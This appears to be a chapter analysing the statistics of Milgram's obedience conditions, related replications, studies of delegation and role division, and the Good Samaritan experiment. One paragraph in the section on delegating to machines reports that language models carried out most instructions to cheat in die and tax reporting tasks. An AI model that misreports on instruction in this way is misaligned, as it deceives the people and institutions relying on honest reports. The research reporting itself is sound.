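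The choice of comparison matters even more for condition 8, in which the learner agreed to take part only if he could leave on request. Milgram calls condition 6 the relevant control and finds that obedience fell by 10 points, which he says could easily be chance. With condition 5 as the control, the fall would be 25 points and the interval, from 4 to 46, would exclude zero. Milgram's choice is right if the second team ran condition 8, but his conclusion that the learner's contract had little influence depends on that choice.

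### One condition after another

Milgram ran his conditions at different times, so a difference between two of them may also reflect what changed in between. Condition 5 came early in the series and Bridgeport came near the end. By then the actors had far more practice, and people in the area had had more time to hear about the experiment. The procedure could also change. Gibson found that in three sessions of condition 2, the experimenter responded to a refusal by leaving the room, apparently to speak to the learner, and came back to say that the learner could continue. Those three sessions could have shifted the condition's obedience rate by at most 7.5 percentage points, but any shift would affect many comparisons because condition 2 is their baseline.

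The 65 per cent obedience rate among women, who were tested late in the series, suggests that obedience had not generally declined by then. This evidence is weak because no women took part earlier. Milgram could have dealt with possible changes over time by mixing several conditions within each week, or by repeating the baseline every month or two.

Chance cannot explain the largest contrasts, and neither can a gradual change in the actors or the public, because obedience jumped between neighbouring conditions. In condition 13, where someone else pressed the switches, 37 of 40 participants obeyed. In the next condition, 14, only one did. Obedience rose from 10 to 40 to 72.5 per cent over conditions 7, 8 and 9. Having peers rebel, removing the experimenter and letting participants choose the shock level all made differences well beyond sampling error, although each of these changes had more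 than one component.

Running one variant at a time also let Milgram test ideas that came from the participants. *The Obedience Experiments* describes the research as exploratory, with Milgram moving gradually from one feature of the situation to the next. Participants said often enough that the learner had accepted a contract that Milgram tested the argument in condition 8, and their remarks about Yale led him to run a variant in Bridgeport. A factorial design would have required him to choose the factors before he heard these comments.

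## Statistical syntheses of the obedience conditions

Comparing two conditions at a time leaves most of Milgram's data unused. To use nearly all of it at once, Haslam and colleagues pooled the 21 conditions in which obeying meant going to 450 volts. These conditions had 740 participants, 323 of whom obeyed. They then used a regression to estimate the effect of each feature of the situation while holding the others constant.

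They coded every condition on their 14 properties. Thirteen are yes-or-no properties, such as whether the experimenter leaves the room, with 0 for the usual procedure and 1 for a departure from it. The other property, the learner's proximity, has four levels and increases from condition 1 to condition 4. Condition 22 has a 1 on three properties because the experimenter is absent, the order is missing and an apparent participant is in charge.

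Neither the participants' sex nor the learner's heart trouble had a reliable effect on obedience once the regression accounted for other differences between the conditions. Among women 65 per cent obeyed, compared with 42 per cent of everyone else. When the learner had mentioned heart trouble at the start, 54 per cent obeyed, compared with 42 per cent in the other conditions. These simple averages are misleading because the comparison groups include people who watched their peers rebel or who chose the shocks themselves, few of whom went to the end.

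### From coefficients to odds

Logistic regression works with odds. The odds of obedience are the number of people who obey divided by the number who don't, so in condition 2, with 25 obedient and 15 defiant participants, they are 25/15 = 1.67. If p is the probability that a participant obeys, the equation is

ln[p/(1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is the code for a property, and each b is that property's coefficient. When a code changes from 0 to 1, the logarithm of the odds changes by b, so the odds are multiplied by eᵇ, which is called the odds ratio.

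The coefficient for the experimenter's absence is −1.14, an odds ratio of about 0.32, so his absence cuts the odds of obedience to about a third. The size of the fall in the obedience rate depends on the starting rate. Starting from condition 2, the odds would fall from 1.67 to 0.53 and the rate from 62.5 to 35 per cent, a drop of about 28 percentage points. If only 10 per cent had obeyed to begin with, the rate would fall to about 3 per cent, a drop of about 7 points. The odds ratio is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.15 to 0.67.

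Eight properties had statistically reliable effects:

| Property | Conditions | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter does not direct anyone to raise the shocks | 11, 14, 22 | 0.06 |
| Fellow teachers refuse to go on | 7 | 0.08 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 24 | 0.13 |
| Two experimenters contradict each other | 15 | 0.13 |
| Experimenter is away | 17, 18, 19, 22 | 0.32 |
| Learner is one step closer | 1 to 4 differ | 0.60 |
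| Apparent participant takes over the experimenter's role | 17, 22 | 3.9 |
| Someone else presses the switches | 13 | 9.2 |

The figure for proximity is an average per step, converted from a coefficient that covers all four distances on a different scale.

The other six properties did not have reliable effects. Three of them are prominent in discussions of Milgram: the prestige of the setting, the participants' sex and the learner's heart trouble. The remaining three are the number of experimenters, the learner's insistence on being free to leave, and peers who urge obedience, although the effect of the last was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

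Pooling the conditions did little to show whether the prestige of the setting affects obedience. Only Bridgeport had a less prestigious setting, and the learner there also mentioned heart trouble, so the regression effectively estimates the effect of prestige by comparing Bridgeport with conditions 5 and 6 combined. The odds ratio is 0.67, with an interval from 0.31 to 1.4, and the other 620 participants barely affect this estimate.

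The evidence on sex differences is better because it does not depend on Milgram's one group of women. In *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years*, Blass (1999) found nine replications that tested both men and women, and eight showed no difference in obedience. In the ninth, an Australian study, 40 per cent of men and 16 per cent of women obeyed.

Haslam and colleagues also compared groups of properties by how well each group predicts who obeys, on a scale from 0 to 1. Properties of the experimenter scored 0.116, and properties of the relation between teacher and learner scored 0.110. They concluded that a theory that covers only the experimenter's influence, or only the learner's, must be incomplete. The scores depend on which changes Milgram made and how drastic they were, so the researchers did not claim that the two influences are equally strong in general.

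### Why a peer in charge seemed to raise obedience

Haslam and colleagues use the term illegitimacy for having an apparent participant in the experimenter's role. Its odds ratio of 3.9 is surprising because it implies that, other things being equal, people obey a peer more readily than a scientist. In the simple averages, obedience was lower with a peer in charge (38 per cent) than otherwise (44 per cent).

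The difference arises because the experimenter was away whenever a peer took over, so the regression compares these conditions with others in which he was away. In condition 17, where he had put the peer in charge, 11 of 20 people (55 per cent) obeyed. In conditions 18 and 19, where he gave the orders himself from a distance, 24 of 80 (30 per cent) did. The odds ratio is 2.9.

Condition 22 raises the estimate further, even though only four of 20 people obeyed the peer there. The experimenter was away and had given no order to raise the shocks, and both facts lower the odds of obedience. Applying their odds ratios to the odds in condition 2 gives 1.67 × 0.06 × 0.32 = 0.03, or fewer than one obedient person in 20. Since four people obeyed, the peer appears in the regression to have raised obedience, and the missing order accounts for the low rate. But the peer's apparent effect depends on an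 extrapolation, because Milgram never ran a condition in which the experimenter left without giving an order and no peer took over.

Predictors that overlap this much are called collinear, and small changes in the data can greatly alter their coefficients. Haslam and colleagues suspect that collinearity produced the odd result. The gap between condition 17 and the two conditions with a distant scientist is 25 percentage points, with an interval from 1 to 49. The interval would include zero if one more person in condition 17 had stopped early, or if condition 19 were the only comparison. It would still exclude zero if condition 18 were the only comparison.

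The codes also leave out a confound. They code the experimenter as equally absent in conditions 17, 18 and 19, but the peer giving the orders in condition 17 was in the room, while the orders in the other two came by telephone or from a recording. People may have obeyed the peer more often simply because it is harder to refuse someone who is present.

The choice of conditions matters too. Haslam and colleagues had good reason to leave out Condition 12, but it was the only one in which an ordinary man took over while the experimenter was still there. Nobody obeyed the ordinary man to the end. Milgram could have separated the two properties by having the experimenter put an ordinary man in charge and then stay in the room without speaking.

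### Properties that occur only once

Seven of the 13 yes-or-no properties each occur in only one condition, and four of these are among the eight with reliable effects. The coefficient for such a property is the number that makes the regression match the obedience rate in that condition, so it includes the effect of everything else peculiar to that condition.

The estimate for intimacy, for example, depends on condition 24, in which only three of 20 people gave every shock to a friend or relative. The others may well have stopped because they cared about him. But condition 24 was also the last in the series, and each session had a different learner in place of the practised accountant. The large pooled sample does not help, because the estimate still depends on those 20 people. The interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.03 to 0.51.

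The same problem affects the two largest effects of fellow teachers. In condition 13, the participant did not press the switches, but he also worked beside a peer who obeyed every order, which was not coded as group pressure to obey. In condition 7, the coefficient combines all the ways the rebellion could have reduced obedience.

The regression's good fit is weak evidence that obedience depended on the properties Haslam and colleagues chose. The regression has 17 adjustable numbers, and the 21 conditions have only 19 different patterns of codes, so it could closely match almost any set of obedience rates, even rates unrelated to those properties.

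The regression also leaves out interactions, so it assumes that each property multiplies the odds by the same amount regardless of the other properties. Milgram's conditions rarely make it possible to check this. Thirteen yes-or-no properties form 78 pairs, but only three pairs occur in all four combinations. All three involve the missing order, and two of them rely on condition 22 and cannot be distinguished from each other. The table shows the possible comparisons.

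| Situation | Ordered to raise the shocks | No such order | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No peers involved | 25 of 40 (condition 2) | 1 of 40 (condition 14) | 65 |
| Peers press for more shocks | 29 of 40 (condition 9) | 7 of 40 (condition 11) | 12 |
| Experimenter away, peer takes over | 11 of 20 (condition 17) | 4 of 20 (condition 22) | 5 |

The regression replaces these three figures with a single one, 16. The three may differ because the experimenter's order matters less when a peer is already pressing for higher shocks, which would be an interaction. They may also differ by chance, because the largest figure depends on one obedient person. If two more people in condition 14 had gone to 450 volts, that figure would drop from 65 to about 21.

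### Refusals at 150 volts

In *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Packer (2008) examined the voltage at which participants stopped in eight of the conditions. In every one, participants were most likely to stop at 150 volts, when the learner first asked to be released. Conditions with more refusals at 150 volts had lower obedience overall, but refusals at other voltages were not related to overall obedience. The learner's growing expressions of pain were not associated with disobedience. Packer suggested that people who disobeyed thought the learner's right to end the experiment overrode the experimenter's orders.

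Condition 1 supports part of this explanation. The learner was silent at 150 volts and nobody stopped before 300, so the voltage alone did not make people refuse. The link between refusals at 150 volts and overall obedience is weaker evidence than it seems, because everyone who stops at 150 volts counts as disobedient. When this is the most common stopping point, more refusals there will usually mean a lower obedience rate.

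The learner's protests always came in the same order, which also makes it hard to separate the effect of his request to be released from the effect of his pain. The participants most troubled by his suffering may have stopped when he asked to be released, and those who remained may have been less likely to react to his later screams. A version in which the learner screamed without asking to leave, or asked to leave before he seemed to be in pain, would have tested Packer's explanation directly.

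Condition 8 indirectly tests Packer's account, since the learner secured the right to leave before the session began. If participants cared about this right, stating it in advance might lower obedience. The regression estimates that it halved the odds of obedience, but the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.21 to 1.2, which includes no effect. Even a true null result would not refute Packer's account, because the learner in the baseline condition also demands to be let out, and participants may recognise his right to stop without hearing it stated at the start.

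Packer's finding shows that many participants paid attention to the learner. In *Shock Treatment*, Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015; a different Haslam) cite it as evidence against explaining obedience through the experimenter's influence alone. In *Replicating Milgram*, Burger (2009) ended his sessions at 150 volts because 79 per cent of Milgram's participants who went past that point had continued to the last switch.

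### Replications across countries and years

To test whether obedience had changed over time, Blass combined 14 replications by other researchers with six of Milgram's conditions in which the learner was in another room. The studies were published between 1963 and 1985. The rank correlation between publication date and obedience rate was 0.002, on a scale where 1 would mean that every later study found more obedience and −1 that every later study found less. Adding four conditions or studies with the learner in the same room changed it only to −0.008.

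This rules out a strong, steady trend but not a moderate one. With only 20 results, a true correlation of around 0.4 in either direction is still plausible. A rank correlation can also miss a fall followed by a rise. The five replications published between 1967 and 1971 found rates from 75 to 91 per cent, four of the five from 1972 to 1974 found 28 to 40 per cent, and the last four found 62.5 to 81 per cent. This pattern could reflect events of the time, but Bond and Smith's warning about explaining conformity results by current events applies here too, because the studies also differed in procedure.

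Comparisons between countries have the same weakness, because there are too few studies from each country to separate the effect of the country from that of the procedure. Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram's Experiment Today?* gives an average of 61 per cent for American studies and 66 per cent for foreign ones, a difference that is not statistically significant. The American rates ranged from 31 to 91 per cent and the foreign ones from 28 to 87.5. The highest foreign rate comes from a South African student project with 16 participants, and the lowest from the Australian study, in which a supposed fellow participant passed on the orders. One of the Jordanian studies tested children as young as six, and the Austrian one used supposedly harmful ultrasound in place of electric shocks.

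Blass nevertheless argued in his article for the Association for Psychological Science that Milgram had found one of the constants of human behaviour. The studies show that high obedience was not peculiar to New Haven in 1961, but the rate was not constant, since the gap between 28 and 91 per cent is far too large to be chance. Experiments that were all meant to repeat Milgram's standard procedure differed almost as much as the variants he designed to raise or lower obedience.

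Blass also took the lack of a trend as indirect evidence against the idea that people who learn about such experiments become better at resisting authority. Shelton tested this idea more directly in an unpublished 1982 dissertation. She had 24 people read a detailed account of Milgram's work and then play the experimenter in a similar study. They knew that the learner was acting, but not that the teacher was too. As the shocks increased, the teacher became distressed, complained of stomach pains and pleaded to stop. Of the 24 participants, 22 still ordered him to continue up to 450 volts.

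## Distance from the harm: the victim's proximity and the division of roles

In Shelton's study, the people who played the experimenter gave orders but never pressed a switch. A common explanation for behaviour like theirs is that harm is easier to cause from a distance, but "distance" can mean several things. *Physical distance* is the space between a person and the victim. *Sensory feedback* is what the person sees, hears or feels of the victim's suffering. *Causal steps* are the actions that other people or machines must take before the harm happens. *Shared responsibility* means that someone else in the chain of command can take the blame.

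Physical distance from the victim and the division of roles do not always go together. A bomber pilot is too far away to see the victims, but nobody else has to act once he releases the bomb. If an official signs an eviction order in front of the family, he can see their distress, but other people will carry out the order.

### Bringing the learner closer

In his first four conditions, Milgram brought the learner closer to the participant each time.

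| No. | Learner's position | What the participant perceived | Gave 450 volts | Average last shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Next room | Pounding on the wall at 300 and 315 volts | 26 of 40 | 405 volts |
| 2 | Next room | Protests and screams through the wall | 25 of 40 | 368 volts |
| 3 | Same room | Sight and sound of the learner | 16 of 40 | 312 volts |
| 4 | Within reach | Sight, sound and touch | 12 of 40 | 268 volts |

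Conditions 1 and 2 differed only in what participants heard from the learner. In condition 2, his protests made clear that he was in pain and wanted to be let out. Almost as many participants went to the end as in condition 1, but some stopped as early as 150 volts, whereas nobody in condition 1 had stopped before 300. These earlier refusals lowered the average shock but did not affect the obedience rate.

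Besides reducing physical distance, Condition 3 let the participant and the learner see each other. Milgram also pointed out that when the learner is behind a wall, the participant and the experimenter are alone together and the learner is an outsider. Moving the learner into the room may therefore have weakened the experimenter's position as well as making the suffering more vivid.

Condition 4 brought participants into physical contact with the learner, but it also gave them a new task. At 150 volts the learner refused to put his hand on the shock plate, and the experimenter ordered the participant to force it down. Some participants may have stopped because they were unwilling to use force on a struggling man, even if they would have pressed another switch.

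Obedience fell by 35 percentage points across the whole series (95 per cent interval 15 to 55), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The estimates for the single steps are much less certain. Moving the learner into the room lowered obedience by 22.5 points (interval 1 to 44), and the intervals for the other two steps include zero. The regression averages the effect over the steps, which obscures the differences between them.

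Milgram ran the four conditions in order of increasing closeness, so a gradual change in the actors or the participants could have looked like an effect of proximity. The psychologist Tomasz Grzyb told Medical Xpress (2024) that he and his colleagues had designed a single experiment to vary the spatial arrangement, partly because Milgram had compared separate experiments run at different times. Condition 5 is some evidence against a gradual change, because it came straight after condition 4 and obedience rose back to 65 per cent with the learner in the next room again.

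Milgram's pilot work without protests is the clearest sign that the victim's feedback matters by itself. Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions* reports that all participants obeyed when they heard nothing from the next room, whereas 35 per cent refused in condition 1, where the learner pounded on the wall. The pilot was not part of Milgram's matched series, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

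### When someone else presses the switch

Condition 13 suggests that having less evidence of harm is not the only reason people obey more at a distance. Participants heard the same protests from the next room as in the baseline condition, but they only read out the word pairs while a confederate pressed the switches. Thirty-seven of 40 continued to the end, compared with 25 of 40 in the baseline, a difference of 30 percentage points with an interval from 13 to 47.

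The confederate's obedience may have encouraged the participants, but that probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Obedience was 20 percentage points higher than in condition 9, where fellow teachers urged the participant to obey but he pressed the switches himself. The interval for this difference runs from 4 to 36 points, so having a smaller part in the act probably had its own effect.

It is harder to say why participants in condition 13 kept going. Those counted as "obedient" had only read questions until someone else pressed the last switch. They may have felt that reading hurt nobody, or thought that the session would go on without them. Milgram could have separated these explanations by telling some participants that the shocks would stop if they stopped reading.

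A participant with a smaller part may also feel less conflict, since he can object to the shocks and still do his own job. But conflict does not reliably lead to refusal. Blass notes that the women in condition 20 obeyed at the same rate as the men in condition 5, although obedient women reported more tension than any of 20 groups of obedient men. Some of that gap could be because the women were more willing to admit to tension.

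### Transmitters and executants

The Australian study in which women obeyed less often than men was mainly about the division of labour. The psychologists Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann, who published it in 1974, split the teacher's job between a *transmitter*, who passed on the experimenter's orders, and an *executant*, who pressed the switches. The real participant had one role and a confederate had the other. Kilham and Mann tested 25 men and 25 women in each role.

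| | Men who obeyed | Women who obeyed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitters | 68% | 40% | 54% |
| Executants | 40% | 16% | 28% |

Transmitters were 26 percentage points more likely to obey than executants, with an interval from about 7 to 45. The gap was similar for men (28 points) and women (24), so there is no sign that the effect of role depended on sex.

The transmitter took orders from the experimenter, while the executant took them from someone who seemed to be another participant. Executants were therefore closer to the harm but also further from the authority, and either difference could have made them more likely to refuse. Another group of executants who took orders directly from the experimenter would have helped to separate the two effects.

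The difference between the sexes was as large as the difference between the roles. Blass notes that male executants had a male learner and female executants a female one, so the women may have been less willing to shock another woman rather than less obedient in general. An American study by Costanzo paired men and women with learners of both sexes and found no difference between male and female participants.

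### Harm through words

The Dutch psychologists Wim Meeus and Quinten Raaijmakers replaced the shocks with a more ordinary harm in *Administrative Obedience* (1986). The victim was an actor posing as a job applicant taking a test. The experimenter ordered participants to interrupt him with 15 increasingly discouraging remarks about his performance. The applicant protested, became visibly tense, and eventually failed the test and lost his chance of the job. Twenty-two of 24 participants made all 15 remarks.

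Participants may have obeyed at this very high rate because the real damage, unemployment, would come later and out of sight, although they spoke the words themselves and could tell that the applicant was upset. They may instead have obeyed because losing a job seemed less serious than a possibly fatal shock. Meeus and Raaijmakers did not vary the delay or the severity, so their results cannot separate these explanations. Comparing their results with Milgram's does not settle the question either, because the experiments took place in different countries more than 20 years apart.

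Their variations are better evidence. Obedience fell to 36 per cent when the experimenter left the room and to 16 per cent when two colleagues rebelled, much as it had in Milgram's series. In a later version, participants had to accept legal liability for any harm to the applicant, and far fewer of them obeyed. The applicant was no closer and his distress was no more obvious, so responsibility seems to matter separately from the victim's proximity. But liability also gave participants a selfish reason to stop, since they could be sued.

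### Commanders and intermediaries

Someone who gives an order is one causal step further from the harm than the person who carries it out, but has more control over whether it happens. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) compared these positions using real, mildly painful shocks. Women in groups of three took turns as commander, agent and victim. In some rounds, the agent decided on each of 60 trials whether to shock the victim to earn five euro cents. In others, the commander decided and the agent had to comply.

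If an extra step made people more willing to cause harm, the same woman should have chosen more shocks as a commander than as a free agent. In the first experiment, women chose slightly more as commanders, averaging 31.6 shocks compared with 29.2 as agents. In the second experiment the result reversed, with 31.3 shocks for commanders and 36.3 for agents. Caspar and colleagues suggest that agents gave more shocks the second time because the victim could no longer tell whether they were following an order. They had not predicted this, and agents in the second experiment also saw the commander's wishes before choosing.

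Giving orders did not make participants feel much less responsible. In the first experiment, they rated their responsibility at 89 per cent when they chose and acted themselves, 82 per cent when they gave orders, and 41 per cent when they followed them. A less direct measure gave a different result. It relies on people's tendency to judge the delay between an action and its effect as shorter when they feel that they caused the effect. Agents judged the delay as shorter when they chose freely, but commanders judged it to be about the same whether they gave the order or only watched. The commanders in the first experiment were judging a delay that began with someone else's key press. In the second, they judged the delay after their own key press, and whether the agent had to obey still made no difference.

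An intermediary passes on an order without deciding on the harm or carrying it out. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), participants either decided whether to order a shock or passed on the experimenter's decision. In one of the studies, with 48 participants, intermediaries sent an average of 27.5 shocks and commanders 22.5. The experimenter had told intermediaries to send 30, while commanders could send as many as they liked, so the difference does not show that intermediaries are crueller. Ten of the 48 refused to pass on some of the orders. Intermediaries rated their responsibility at 56 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for commanders.

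The same study contains a cleaner test of shared responsibility. Commanders gave their orders either to a person or to a simple robot, while the victim's location, the video of the victim's hand and the number of steps stayed the same. Commanders felt more responsible when the robot carried out the order (86 per cent), and their brains responded more strongly to the victim's pain. But they ordered almost the same number of shocks, 22.6 with the robot and 22.5 with the person. Across participants, those who felt more responsible ordered fewer shocks on average, but raising commanders' sense of responsibility by this amount did not change how many they ordered.

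Burger, Girgis and Manning (2011) also found a link between responsibility and refusal when they analysed what participants said during a partial replication of Milgram's experiment. According to the summary in FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a sense of personal responsibility was important in decisions to resist, while concern for the victim made people reluctant but did not necessarily make them stop. People who have already decided to refuse may be more likely to talk about responsibility, so the comments do not establish whether the sense of responsibility came before the decision.

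### Delegating to a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examined delegation without a suffering victim. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple computer program do it. Those who delegated instructed the program by stating which number to report for each roll, by choosing a set of examples for it to learn from, or by setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

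About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When a machine reported for them, the figure fell to about 75 per cent if they gave it explicit rules, 50 per cent if they gave it examples and 15 per cent if they used the dial. All three methods put one machine between the participant and the report, so the number of causal steps cannot explain the differences between them. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions let people profit from cheating without explicitly telling the machine to cheat.

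The way the researchers counted honesty exaggerates the contrast. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have been scored as honest about 14 per cent of the time. But the main results held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead, so the scoring probably didn't produce the whole effect.

Whether the delegate was a person or a machine mattered much less to the people giving instructions. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between human and machine delegates. In a similar experiment on tax, participants asked machines to declare 83 per cent of their income and humans 85 per cent.

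Delegation can also improve behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation when people let artificial agents play for them in a game where a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. It also describes an earlier experiment in which people who could choose a human agent to divide money for them tended to pick agents who gave away the least.

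In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, human delegates carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Adding a person to the chain may make it easier to ask for something wrong, but that person can also refuse. Four language models, all since superseded, carried out about 95 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax task. They refused more often when the researchers added an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the instructions.

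## Crossed factors and a disputed null result in the Good Samaritan experiment

In December 1970, the Princeton psychologists Darley and Batson tested a gentler moral reminder than an explicit ban (*From Jerusalem to Jericho*, 1973). They had seminary students prepare a short talk, in some cases on the parable of the Good Samaritan, and then sent them past a man who seemed to need help.

In the parable, a priest and a Levite, who served in the temple, walk past a man robbers have left half dead. A Samaritan, whose people were religious outcasts, stops and looks after him. Darley and Batson guessed that the priest and the Levite had their minds on religion and were in a hurry. They turned these guesses into two factors and crossed them. They predicted that being in a hurry would make students less likely to help, and that thinking about the parable would not make them more likely to.

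### Six conditions in an alley

Sixty-seven students at Princeton Theological Seminary filled in questionnaires about their religion, and 47 of them took part in the experiment. An assistant gave each student either the parable of the Good Samaritan or a text about careers open to seminary graduates, to use as the basis for a talk of three to five minutes. He then said the talk would be recorded in the building next door. He told some students that they were late and had better hurry, others that the people there were ready for them, and the rest that they might have to wait a few minutes.

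On the way, each student passed a confederate slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, who coughed twice and groaned. If the student stopped, the man said he had a respiratory condition, had just taken a pill and only needed to rest. The confederate scored each student from 0 to 5 without knowing which experimental condition the student was in. A student got 0 for not noticing that the man might need help, 1 for noticing but doing nothing, and 2 for helping indirectly, for example by telling someone in the next building. Stopping to ask scored 3, insisting on taking the man inside scored 4, and refusing to leave him or taking him somewhere else scored 5.

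This procedure avoided two weaknesses of Milgram's series. Darley and Batson assigned students to conditions at random within each day and finished in three days, so a gradual change in the actor or the participants could not easily be mistaken for an effect of the situation. The students also met the man between two tasks, when they had less reason to think that anyone was studying them. Darley and Batson excluded four students who were suspicious anyway and three whose sessions had gone wrong, which left 40.

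The table shows how many students in each condition offered direct or indirect help, with the average score in brackets.

| Talk | Low hurry | Medium hurry | High hurry | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parable | 4 of 5 (3.8) | 5 or 6 of 10 (2.0) | 0 or 1 of 4 (1.0) | 10 of 19 (2.3) |
| Careers | 1 of 3 (1.7) | 4 or 5 of 12 (1.7) | 0 or 1 of 6 (0.5) | 6 of 21 (1.3) |
| Both | 5 of 8 (3.0) | 10 of 22 (1.8) | 1 of 10 (0.7) | 16 of 40 (1.8) |

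Darley and Batson published the average scores and the overall percentages but not the counts in the six cells. Most of the counts can be calculated from these figures. For example, the five unhurried students assigned the parable scored 19 points in total. Three helpers could have contributed at most 15 points and two non-helpers at most 2, so at least four of these students must have helped. The three unhurried students assigned the careers talk scored 5 points, which requires at least one helper. Since only five of the eight unhurried students helped, four must have been in the parable group and one in the careers group. The only uncertainty is whether the single helper in the high-hurry condition was going to talk about the parable or about careers.

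The groups are so uneven because a randomization mistake put too many students in the medium-hurry condition. Only four students were both late and due to speak on the parable. This matters for the experiment's most famous detail, that on several occasions a student on his way to talk about the Good Samaritan stepped right over the man.

### What crossing gained

Each student had both a topic and a degree of hurry, so he contributed to both comparisons. Two separate experiments would have needed about twice as many students to estimate both effects as precisely. Crossing the factors also let Darley and Batson check whether the effect of the topic depended on hurry. Students with the parable scored 2.1 points higher than those with the careers talk when unhurried, but only 0.5 points higher when late.

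This could be an interaction in which hurry cancels the effect of the parable, but 40 people in six cells are far too few to tell. The parable's advantage shrank by 1.6 points between low and high hurry, with a 95 per cent interval from a 1.8-point increase to a 5.0-point decrease. The whole scale has only five points, so the interval excludes almost nothing. Darley and Batson's test found no significant interaction, but with so few people it could hardly have detected one unless the interaction was enormous.

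The estimate for hurry alone is better. Helping fell from 63 per cent among unhurried students to 10 per cent among late ones, a drop of 52.5 percentage points with a rough interval from 14 to 91. Hurry therefore probably reduced helping, but the effect could be anywhere from modest to very large.

### Whether the parable made a difference

Darley and Batson conclude that thinking about the Good Samaritan "did not increase helping behavior". Yet 53 per cent of students assigned the parable helped, compared with 29 per cent of those assigned the careers talk. The forum post *Good Samaritans in experiments* objects that the paper treats a statistically non-significant difference as no difference.

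The formula used for Milgram's conditions shows how little the comparison settles. The difference is 10/19 − 6/21 = 0.24, or 24 percentage points, and the margin is

1.96 × √[(0.526 × 0.474)/19 + (0.286 × 0.714)/21] = 0.30

The interval runs from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 54. The parable may therefore have had no effect, or it may have caused a rise of 50 points, about as large as the estimated effect of hurry.

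The estimate of 24 points is probably a little too high, because the students with the parable happened to be less hurried. Five of those 19 students had time to spare and four were late, while three of the 21 with the careers talk had time to spare and six were late. Given the helping rates at each level of hurry, this imbalance alone would produce a gap of about 5 points.

A non-significant result is weak evidence against an effect that the experiment would probably have missed. If the parable really raised helping from 29 to 53 per cent, an experiment of this size would reach significance only about one time in three. Darley and Batson would have needed about 130 students, more than three times as many as they had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that increase.

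The mistake is easier to make when researchers predict that there will be no effect. Darley and Batson wrote that both of their predictions about the situation were confirmed, but the only support for the one about the parable was a small experiment's failure to find a significant difference. By that standard, the fewer people researchers test, the more likely they are to confirm such a prediction. Elsewhere in the paper, Darley and Batson more carefully acknowledged that the results leaned towards an effect, and concluded that reminders of helping norms mattered less than many people would expect.

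Researchers can claim evidence of no effect only if their confidence interval is narrow enough to exclude every effect that would matter. If the smallest difference in helping that matters is 10 percentage points, and about 40 per cent of people help, they need around 185 people in each group for a margin of error of 10 points. If they then found no difference at all, they could reasonably say that the parable had little or no effect.

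The forum post ends with the opposite mistake. It concludes that preparing a talk on the parable makes people more likely to help, which the data favour but do not establish.

Later descriptions have also dropped the cautious wording. *Who helps the samaritan?*, a report on a later experiment, describes the 1973 study as evidence against the idea that religion makes people more helpful. The parable is both religious and about helping, so even a clear effect in 1973 would not have shown which of the two was responsible. The later experiment improved on this design by giving Christian students kind verses attributed to the Bible, kind verses attributed to American statesmen, or quotations unrelated to kindness.

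### How far the data should change someone's mind

In 1975 the psychologist Anthony Greenwald challenged the no-effect conclusion with a Bayesian reanalysis. Bayesian methods can weigh evidence for "no effect" as well as against it, because they compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The rule is

odds after the data = odds before the data × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. The counts of helpers are enough to illustrate such an analysis.

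The "no effect" hypothesis here is that both groups have the same helping rate, with every rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely beforehand. The rival hypothesis is that the parable raises helping, with every pair of rates equally likely as long as the parable group's is higher. In the experiment, 10 of 19 people helped in the parable group and 6 of 21 in the other. Averaged over all the rates each hypothesis allows, the probability of this result is about 2.2 times as high if the parable raises helping. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the probability of an effect at 69 per cent, and someone who had thought "no effect" three times as likely should put it at about 42 per cent.

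The Bayes factor depends on what the rival hypothesis predicts. If that hypothesis treats the parable as equally likely to lower or raise helping, the factor falls to about 1.2, and the data barely help to choose between the hypotheses. The factor would be about 3.4 if the rival hypothesis had predicted exactly the two observed rates and the "no effect" hypothesis exactly the overall rate of 40 per cent. A commenter on the forum post guesses that the experiment supplies 3 to 4 bits of evidence, or a factor of 8 to 16, which is far more than these counts can provide.

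Studies of religious reminders are one possible outside source for the prior odds. *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers* tested such reminders with a game in which one person decides how much money to give another. Subtle reminders did not increase giving, and a meta-analysis of the available studies gave a similar result. Explicit reminders may have increased giving slightly among religious participants. Seminary students reading a parable most resemble those participants, so a small effect seems more plausible than one of 24 points. The comparison is limited, however, because giving away money in a laboratory is a different decision from stopping for a sick stranger.

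### The students' religion

Darley and Batson reduced the questionnaires to three measures. *Religion as means* is religion that serves other purposes, such as status, *religion as end* is religion valued for itself, and *religion as quest* is a continuing search for meaning. None predicted who helped. This null result has the same weakness as the one about the parable, because with 40 people even a correlation near zero is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.3 in either direction.

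Among the 16 students who helped, those who scored higher on quest tended to score lower on the helping scale (a correlation of −0.53). Darley and Batson attributed this to the students with the top helping scores, some of whom kept insisting on helping the man after he had repeatedly told them he was all right. They suggested that helpers who scored high on quest paid more attention to what he said he needed.

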